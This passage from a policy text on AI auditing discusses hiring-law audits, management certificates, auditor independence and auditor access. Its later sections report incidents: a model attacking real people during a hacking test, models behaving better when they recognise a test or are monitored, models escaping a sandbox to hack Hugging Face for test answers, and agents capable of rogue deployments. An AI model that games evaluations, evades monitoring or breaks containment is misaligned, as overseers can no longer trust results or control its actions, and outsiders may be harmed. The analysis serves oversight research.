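Auditors knew about these weaknesses. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's intention but thought it worked badly. One complained that the official guidance hardly mentions how to sample data, so an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because about half the American population is male. An auditor can put those numbers into the required table, and readers won't be able to tell them from recorded data.

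All of Edelman's conditions were present. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers, developers, law firms and auditors together filled the gaps. Groves and colleagues also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. Some auditors offered to make clients "audit ready", and two found it more lucrative to sell wider services in responsible AI than to help only with an audit.

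Even the paperwork got little scrutiny. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law mainly by responding to complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm played a part. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and judged that enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring algorithms, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

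Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that the department knew its technical expertise was limited but did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office. Better reviewers would have caught more missing dates and tables, but they would still have been checking whether employers had published what the law requires. An employer with a badly biased tool could have passed.

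Enforcement of Local Law 144 may now get tougher, although what the law requires of a biased tool has not changed. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, so its reviews would go beyond documents. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

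### Management-system certificates

AI developers can also obtain certificates for how they manage AI. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

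A company that wants a certificate first decides which parts of its business the management system covers. It lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it left out any that the standard suggests. An outside certification body reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. The certifier can object if the company skipped a risk assessment or ignored the result, so certification depends on more than having the documents.

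An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not attest that any particular model is safe, fair or accurate. The standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers and no minimum impact ratio, and it could hardly do so, since it applies to hospitals and banks as well as frontier developers. Suppose a developer's procedure calls for a weapons test before each release, and the model gives dangerous help in 7% of conversations. If the staff ran the test and recorded the 7%, and a manager with the right authority accepted the risk for documented reasons, the certifier may have no grounds to object. To judge what the certificate does cover, a customer would need to know which products are in its scope and which controls the company left out.

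### What process checks are good for

For some claims about AI, an auditor can check little beyond how the developer makes decisions. No test of today's model can show whether a developer will keep a promise to stop training if a model crosses a danger threshold. But an auditor can find out who has the power to stop a training run, whether that person would lose a bonus by doing so, and what happened the last time a result came close to the threshold. The same goes for risks that nobody can yet measure well, such as a model undermining human control. If auditors waited for a good measure before checking anything, the developer's word would be the only evidence.

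An auditor can also test whether a process works even when it cannot measure the final outcome. GAO investigators did this when they submitted a gas-powered alarm clock to Energy Star, without measuring any appliance's energy use. With the board's agreement, an AI auditor could put a falsified safety result in the file for a release decision and see whether anyone notices, a test the developer could not pass by keeping better minutes.

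Documentation sometimes changes behaviour too. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's theory, argues that managers' versions of legal compliance are not always bad for workers. One of the New York auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to think about responsible AI, and that the audit left each company with a single document describing its system. Another thought such a document helped ordinary staff see that they could have a say in how their company used AI. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided automated tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the people who replaced the tools, whom nobody audits, were less biased.

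The best argument for keeping records is that somebody may need them later. An applicant who suspects discrimination has little evidence, and a published ratio of 0.6 gives a lawyer a starting point. One interviewee made this point, though another thought a rejected applicant would still find the burden of proof impossible to meet. Unlike New York's law, Connecticut's new AI law, the relevant part of which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. But Cunningham and Witt note that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they hear discrimination claims. This will reward serious testing if judges ask what the tests found and what the employer did about it, but judges who are satisfied that a test took place will repeat the mistake that Edelman described.

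But companies have a reason not to make records that can hurt them in court, or to keep those records private, as some of New York's employers seem to have done. A legislature can change that incentive. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what they disclose under a local law. A safe harbour would encourage employers to publish bad results, but it would also weaken the lawsuits that make those results worth having.

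## Independence from the developer

Employers in New York can choose who audits their hiring tools, and Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that had never published a failing result. That auditor may have had good clients, it may be dishonest, or it may have unconsciously learned which kinds of report bring clients back. Readers cannot tell which, because its income depends on the employers whose tools it audits. An auditor is independent of a developer if reporting an adverse finding would not put its future work, pay, career prospects or friendships at risk.

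Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence affects its finding, and independent in appearance if a well-informed outsider has no reason to doubt that. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the second idea into a rule in 2000, under which a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts must consider the auditor capable of impartial judgement. Rules mostly deal with appearance because nobody can directly observe what influenced an auditor's finding.

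A rule can make auditors look more independent without making them much more independent. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) makes this criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act's widely praised rotation rule requires a new lead partner every five years but lets the company keep the same accounting firm. The Act also bans auditors from selling various other services to the companies they audit, but it still lets them sell tax services.

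### Six kinds of tie

An auditor can be free of one tie and still have the others, so it helps to ask about them separately.

- Who selects the auditor? A company with a choice has reason to pick someone likely to approve. Car owners do this with emissions tests, according to research that Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed for lessons about AI audits.
- Who pays? Even a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result creates a tie if the auditor hopes for another one next year.
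- Who can dismiss the auditor? Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, and auditors know it.
- Who will employ the auditor's staff next? Accountants at all levels often take jobs with companies they have audited. Somebody who hopes for such a job has a reason to be agreeable that appears in no contract.
- Who are the auditor's friends? An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient with those they had inspected before.
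- Is the auditor reviewing its own advice? A firm that helped write a developer's safety framework will not enjoy finding that the framework is useless. Advice also brings in money. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than audits, although researchers still disagree about how far this affected their audits.

### When honesty pays

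Suppose an auditor discovers that a client's claim is false and expects to lose the client by reporting it. If the auditor stays silent, it keeps future fees worth *F*. But with probability *p* somebody will expose its silence, and it will then lose *L* in fines, lawsuits and reputation. An auditor that cares only about money gains from honesty only if *pL* > *F*.

Suppose an auditor can keep $2 million in future fees by staying silent about a problem, but would lose $10 million if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss from silence is $500,000, so silence is more profitable. Reporting the problem becomes more profitable once the chance exceeds 20%. At 25%, for example, the expected loss is $2.5 million. A legislature that could not raise the chance above 5% would have to raise the loss above $40 million to make reporting more profitable, which would bankrupt many small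 auditors.

If the client would drop an honest auditor only with probability *d*, the condition becomes *pL* > *dF*. For an auditor that the client can neither choose nor dismiss, *d* is close to zero, so even a small chance of exposure satisfies the condition.

The formula understates the pressure on real auditors. A large firm may easily withstand the loss of a client, but the partner who manages that client and writes the report may not. The fees also disappear at once, whereas exposure may take years or never happen. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people who face a certain loss tend to gamble to avoid it, even at the risk of a larger one. Some auditors would therefore stay silent even at 25%.

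### Bias without dishonesty

The formula describes an auditor who knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Moore and colleagues think such auditors are the exception. Auditors who want a particular answer notice the evidence for it and scrutinise the evidence against it more harshly, and most believe they are being fair. They also become complicit gradually. An auditor lets a doubtful practice pass one year, has to justify that decision when the client goes slightly further the next, and by the fourth year is helping to hide the whole history.

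*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depend on whom they work for. It studied 139 professional auditors from a large American accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference was modest, but it is striking that there was any, since no money was at stake and no client existed.

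In a second experiment, members of the public acted as advisers to the buyer or seller of a company. They then gave a private valuation and earned a bonus if it came close to a neutral panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure. Advisers on a flat fee were not significantly less biased than those whose pay rose with their client's success.

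This finding suggests that changing how auditors are paid may not be enough to fix audits. An auditor on a flat fee may still think of the developer as the client and interpret the evidence from its point of view. Heavier penalties for fraud won't help much either, because auditors who are biased in this way don't think they are committing fraud. The result may not fully apply to auditors, though, because the advisers were amateurs in a short exercise and had been told to take a side, which no auditor should be told to do.

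### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards were good. Auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report.

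Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

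1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges revisited a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning and measured the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

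The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the other plants to find out what auditors did under the old rules. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just within it, at 75–100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

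The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between readings). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This makes sense because the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest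 report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where a plant was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to try each separately. The random comparison therefore can't show how much of the 80% came from assignment and how much from back-checks or pay. There are some clues. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise back-check there. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the results.

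There are also reasons to think the parts depend on each other. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors will compete to be lenient. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe. If back-checks are the only change, auditors can still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A government that copied only the cheapest part would have little reason to expect the same result.

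Gujarat's 2015 guidelines require both random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade if the people double-checking the work started colluding with auditors.

### Credit ratings and inspected auditors

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Some charge the investors who use the ratings, and others charge the borrowers. Duflo and colleagues describe a study of companies rated by one agency of each kind. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency that charged borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Another study covered one agency's ratings of bundled debts, the kind of product that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings was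 more accurate than the team closer to the business side, though both presumably had access to similar information and expertise. The difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

These comparisons are not experiments, so borrowers with more business to offer may also differ in other ways. But the results agree with those from Gujarat, and they come from a field closer to AI, where the auditor has to forecast a risk rather than just measure emissions.

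American accounting took a different approach after Enron. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish bad audit firms. In the formula, the law left *F* unchanged and tried to raise *p*. Raji and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this helped. One found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. The other found that inspections drove lower-quality auditors out of the market. The first is weaker evidence, because a country that keeps American inspectors out may also have weaker auditing for other reasons.

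The PCAOB also uses publicity as a threat. If an audit firm fixes a defect within 12 months, the board agrees not to publish it. This gives firms a strong reason to improve, but investors don't learn about the defects that firms have corrected.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard case because its certification fell between self-certification and an external audit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers do part of its certification work, applying government standards on its behalf. The FAA once appointed the engineers who did this work at Boeing, and they reported to the FAA. From 2009, Boeing selected them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

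Such engineers had legal authority to withhold approval, which most AI auditors lack, and they knew the aircraft better than any visitor could. But almost every tie in the list above bound them to Boeing, which chose them, paid them and decided their promotions. They ate lunch with colleagues whose deadlines depended on the engineers' signatures. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

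It isn't clear how much of this to blame on the engineers' lack of independence. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company can deceive an independent examiner too, and may find it easier if the examiner has less inside knowledge. Congress seems to have accepted part of that argument. Its 2020 reform kept the delegation, so Boeing still pays the engineers' salaries, but it required the FAA to approve each engineer and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

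An AI developer could have its own employees certify models for a government, as Boeing employees have done for aircraft. The evidence from Boeing suggests this would be better than a system card alone, because a regulator sets the standard and can remove a certifier. But calling it an external audit would be misleading, because the certifiers' careers would still depend on the company's approval.

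### Ties in AI auditing

Developers often choose and pay their own examiners, as Anthropic did when it hired Apollo Research to test Claude Opus 4. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, also controlled the scope of the audit it commissioned from the consulting firm ORCAA, according to Raji and colleagues. They report that ORCAA reviewed the documents for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the data or models. They argue that if a company selects the auditor, pays it and decides what it may examine, and little happens afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself.

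The market for frontier AI audits is also very small, so one developer can provide a large share of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and $1 million or more at the next. Other professions commonly start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers, for equal fees, would get 20% from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with plenty of other work.

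An auditor needs a lot of computing power to test a model properly, so it is reasonable for the developer to supply free computing credits. If the auditor can use the credits only for that audit, they are a form of access. If it can also spend them on its own research, they are income, and the auditor has the same reason to avoid losing them as it would have with a fee. Early access to new models can create the same incentive for a research group that takes no money, because that access depends on the developer's goodwill.

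Funding an audit through donations removes the developer's fee but can create other ties to the developer. A foundation's money may come from shares in the developer, or its staff may be close to the developer's executives. Donors can also give an auditor a reason to exaggerate, since a donor who gives because AI seems dangerous may prefer an alarming report to a dull one. Readers therefore need to know more about an auditor's funding than whether it is independent of the developer.

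Staff move between developers and auditors, and some who join auditors still own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own equity in the companies, and that former employees of a private company may find it hard to sell quickly. They propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Moves from auditor to developer are harder to police, because the conflict of interest starts when an auditor begins to hope for a job with the developer, long before there is an offer to disclose.

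### Changing who chooses and who pays

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also recommend an oversight board to set the rules and discipline auditors who break them. Brundage and colleagues propose several of the same remedies. Each remedy addresses only some of the auditor's ties to the developer.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
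|---|---|---|
| Central fund | The developer no longer pays the auditor directly | The developer may still choose a lenient one |
| Random assignment | The developer cannot select or dismiss the auditor | Friendships and hopes of a job |
| Cooling-off period | Staff must wait before moving between auditor and developer | Friendships, and a smaller supply of experts |
| Ban on selling advice to audit clients | The auditor does not review its own work | The audit fee |
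| Rotation | Auditor and developer have less time to grow close | Each new auditor has to learn the company |
| Auditor of auditors | A suppressed finding is more likely to come out | Every tie to the developer |

The evidence for rotating auditors is the most mixed of these measures. One accounting study found few benefits from changing the lead audit partner, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners caught errors their predecessors had missed. But a new auditor may need months to understand how an AI developer trains and tests its models, and the developer may have released another model by then.

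Random assignment has better evidence but hardly any precedent. Raji and colleagues compare ten American schemes for third-party audits. In six, the company picks a private auditor, and in the other four a public agency does the audit. Gujarat's regulator now assigns private auditors, but none of the ten schemes does this. Assignment also has to be compulsory, because a developer that dislikes its auditor could otherwise leave the scheme. Even in Gujarat, where a plant could be closed for not submitting an audit, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year.

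Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on payment models and want progress by the end of 2026. But they require payment from another source only at their third level of assurance, which they consider not yet feasible. At the two levels they recommend for now, a developer could still pay its auditor, subject to disclosure and, at the second level, cooling-off periods and limits on dependence on one client. That may be realistic while audits are voluntary. But the auditing industry could come to rely on payment by developers, the arrangement they most want to avoid, and established auditors would then have a reason to defend it.

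An auditor of auditors would be easier to add to the present system. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. If it repeated one audit in five and caught every suppressed finding in those audits, the chance of exposure in the earlier example would rise from 5% to 24%. The expected loss would rise to $2.4 million, slightly more than the $2 million in fees. Measurements would be the easiest part to repeat, by giving a second team the same model and access. Judgements about danger thresholds are harder to check this way, but the body could at least establish whether the first auditor ran the tests it described and whether it left out inconvenient results.

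One objection to requiring auditors to be independent is that the few people competent to audit a frontier developer know one another, and many have worked at the same companies. A strict ban on ties would leave audits to people who don't understand the systems, and a developer could mislead them easily. Assigning auditors at random also does little to ensure independence if only three are available and all of them are friends of the developer's head of safety.

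In a third experiment, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that advisers who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients were not significantly more biased than those who had never met them. This is only slightly reassuring, because a short chat about hobbies creates a much weaker tie than ten years of friendship, and the figures on supplier audits suggest that familiarity does matter. But friendship is only one of the ties between an auditor and a developer. An auditor who likes the developer's staff is in a stronger position if the developer cannot end the contract over criticism.

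An audit can also separate expertise from responsibility. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, under a lead auditor who has no such history. They admit that the lead could become a front for the insiders who do the real work, and suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help. The people who check an auditor's work can also come from outside the auditing business. Engineering colleges did Gujarat's back-checks, and because they never audited this class of plant themselves, they had no clients among the factories to lose. Security firms and university laboratories outside the small circle that designs an AI auditor's tests could rerun many of them.

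## Access to the system and the company

An auditor that is independent of a developer can still miss a false claim if the developer shows it too little. Access means the systems, data, documents and people that the auditor may examine. For example, METR's staff never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, so even complete independence would not have let them contradict OpenAI about it before its release.

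Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's workings, and might show the probability it gave each possible next word. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity as it produces an answer, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests.

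It helps to consider these kinds of access roughly from least to most and ask which additional claims each would let an auditor refute. The order is not strict, since a company could hand over its model weights but hide its meeting minutes.

### From the public product to the minutes

Suppose again that a developer claims its model refuses to help make weapons. Anyone with an account can disprove that claim for the public product by getting it to help. But if the product refuses, the user can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the request, so they learn little about what would happen if the filter failed.

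A developer that arranges black-box testing can also give the auditor unreleased versions, generous usage limits and the option to turn off filters. The auditor could then refute a claim about a model before its release, or a claim that the latest version is safer than the previous one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. It also points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access.

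When a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, an auditor can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer. To refute the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an auditor therefore needs a version without safeguards, often called "helpful-only". Brundage and colleagues recommend such versions because testing them shows how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

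Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from users. If a model wrote a plan to give a wrong answer, an auditor who can read the plan could refute a claim that the answer was an honest mistake. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that a mistake was honest. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who trusted the written reasoning might have concluded that the model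 had misunderstood the situation.

White-box access lets an auditor search systematically for inputs that break a model instead of guessing. A computer can use the model's internals to calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would change the output, and then use it to search for a failure step by step. With language models, this often produces gibberish strings that no human tester would think of. An auditor could use them to refute a claim that the model withstands attack.

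This advantage is smaller for language models than for image models, because a computer can adjust a pixel slightly but not a word. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that people still write some of the most effective ones. Attackers have also beaten closed models with attacks they developed on open models.

Being able to fine-tune the model probably makes a bigger difference. Developers try to train dangerous behaviour out of their models, but several studies found that a little further training on harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. An auditor who can fine-tune a model could therefore refute a developer's claim that it no longer has some dangerous knowledge. Such a finding matters most if customers are also allowed to fine-tune the model, or if someone could steal the weights.

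White-box access can also help an auditor confirm a claim. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. Black-box tests can only collect examples of answers that look unbiased. The evidence would be stronger if the auditor could show that the model's internals don't represent whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, because the model can't tailor its answers to a difference it doesn't represent. But the methods for showing this are imperfect, and in 2024 nobody had worked out how to analyse a large model so thoroughly.

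Training records let an auditor check a developer's claims about how a model was developed. If a developer says its model was not trained on the questions in a published test, for example, an auditor who can search the training data may find them there. Access to the developer's code also makes fine-tuning access more useful, because the auditor can skip most of the work of finding the right settings, which can take weeks or months. A full list of internal tests would show whether the system card included only those with favorable results.

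To assess the risk from a whole company, an auditor needs access to the models the company has not released. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

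Some of a developer's claims are about the company rather than how its model behaves. If a developer says its safety team approved a release, the auditor has to read the decision record and ask the team. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff in several departments because practice can differ from policy, and auditors won't find a habit of skipping steps in a policy document. It also helps to know who wrote a reassuring report and what the writer stood to gain.

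### What a clean record proves

More access gives an auditor more ways to find a failure. As with red-teaming, one failure is enough to refute a claim that a model never helps with weapons, but the claim could still be false after a thousand refusals.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much a clean test record proves. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of uses and an auditor runs *n* independent tests. The chance that the model passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the model does pass them all and that chance is below 5%, the auditor can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

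An auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To rule out rates above one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

Even this limit depends on assumptions that real tests often break. If the auditor writes 50 requests and rewords each one 20 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording, the thousand tests provide only as much evidence as 50, and the limit rises to about 6%. The tests must also resemble real use. A thousand requests in English put no limit on failures in Welsh, and an attacker looks for requests that work instead of picking them at random.

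If a claim allows for some failures, a single failure may not refute it. Suppose a developer claims that its model fails once in 10,000 uses. If the claim is true, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has nearly a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure, but only about a 0.5% chance of seeing two or more. One failure would be a reason to test further, and two would be good evidence against the claim.

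### When a careful test misleads

A diligent auditor can also reach the wrong conclusion if the system it examined is not the one in use. A model's behavior for customers depends on its standing instructions, its filters, its tools and the software that chooses which model handles each request. A developer can change any of these without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor could correctly find the main product well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. They want auditors to check that the audited model matches the one in use, and findings to expire when something important changes.

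Even when auditors test the right system, it may behave differently during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The laboratories measured emissions correctly, but it took measurements on the road to show that the cars polluted far more there.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report AISI published in December, found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news account of the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

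A small experiment on a public model suggests how much a model's behaviour might change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

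In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the score substantially in the other. An auditor therefore can't just lower good results by a standard amount. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because OpenAI has records of real use, and an outside auditor would need those records to do the same.

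Anthropic used interpretability tools to look inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it had recognised a test and let this affect a choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how much recognising tests had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

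Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence even if the model had reasoned that nothing was real, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as an important sign of a fault. When a model recognises a test, this mainly weakens the evidence from good results, which the rule of three already limits.

### AI Assurance Levels

Because audits depend so heavily on access, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state how far readers can rely on it. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" for this.

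| Level | Time needed | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, mainly through black-box tests, plus the model's written reasoning and some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
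| 3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, all relevant decisions and staff, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and sites as well, with unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

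A level 1 auditor could find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, but would probably not learn of a model the company had kept secret. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and can catch carelessness or cherry-picked results. An auditor has a good chance of catching deliberate deception only at level 3 or above.

Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels, 3 and 4, are not yet feasible, partly because the auditor would have to show that the company had not trained a model in secret. That requires accounting for the company's computing power, much as a financial auditor accounts for cash, which is technically difficult. Level 3 also calls for cryptographic records of how the company trained each model. Level 4 has to withstand a rich company that is determined to cheat, so it would need chips that can prove what they ran, logs that reveal tampering,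 and laboratories that take sample chips apart. Brundage and colleagues compare Level 4 to checking compliance with an arms treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI.

A January 2026 forecast had level 2 ready by the middle of that year. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Level 3 and level 4 could each cost several million dollars a year. Actual assessments don't always fit the scheme. METR's examination of four companies included secret internal models, which goes well beyond level 1, but its assessment window was only a month.

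### What an incident investigator needs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR responded with a list of what outsiders would need to investigate such an incident, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises:

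- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened
- interviews with staff
- the ability to run AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training

METR would also like to see experiments that remove part of the training data to find out whether that data influenced the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

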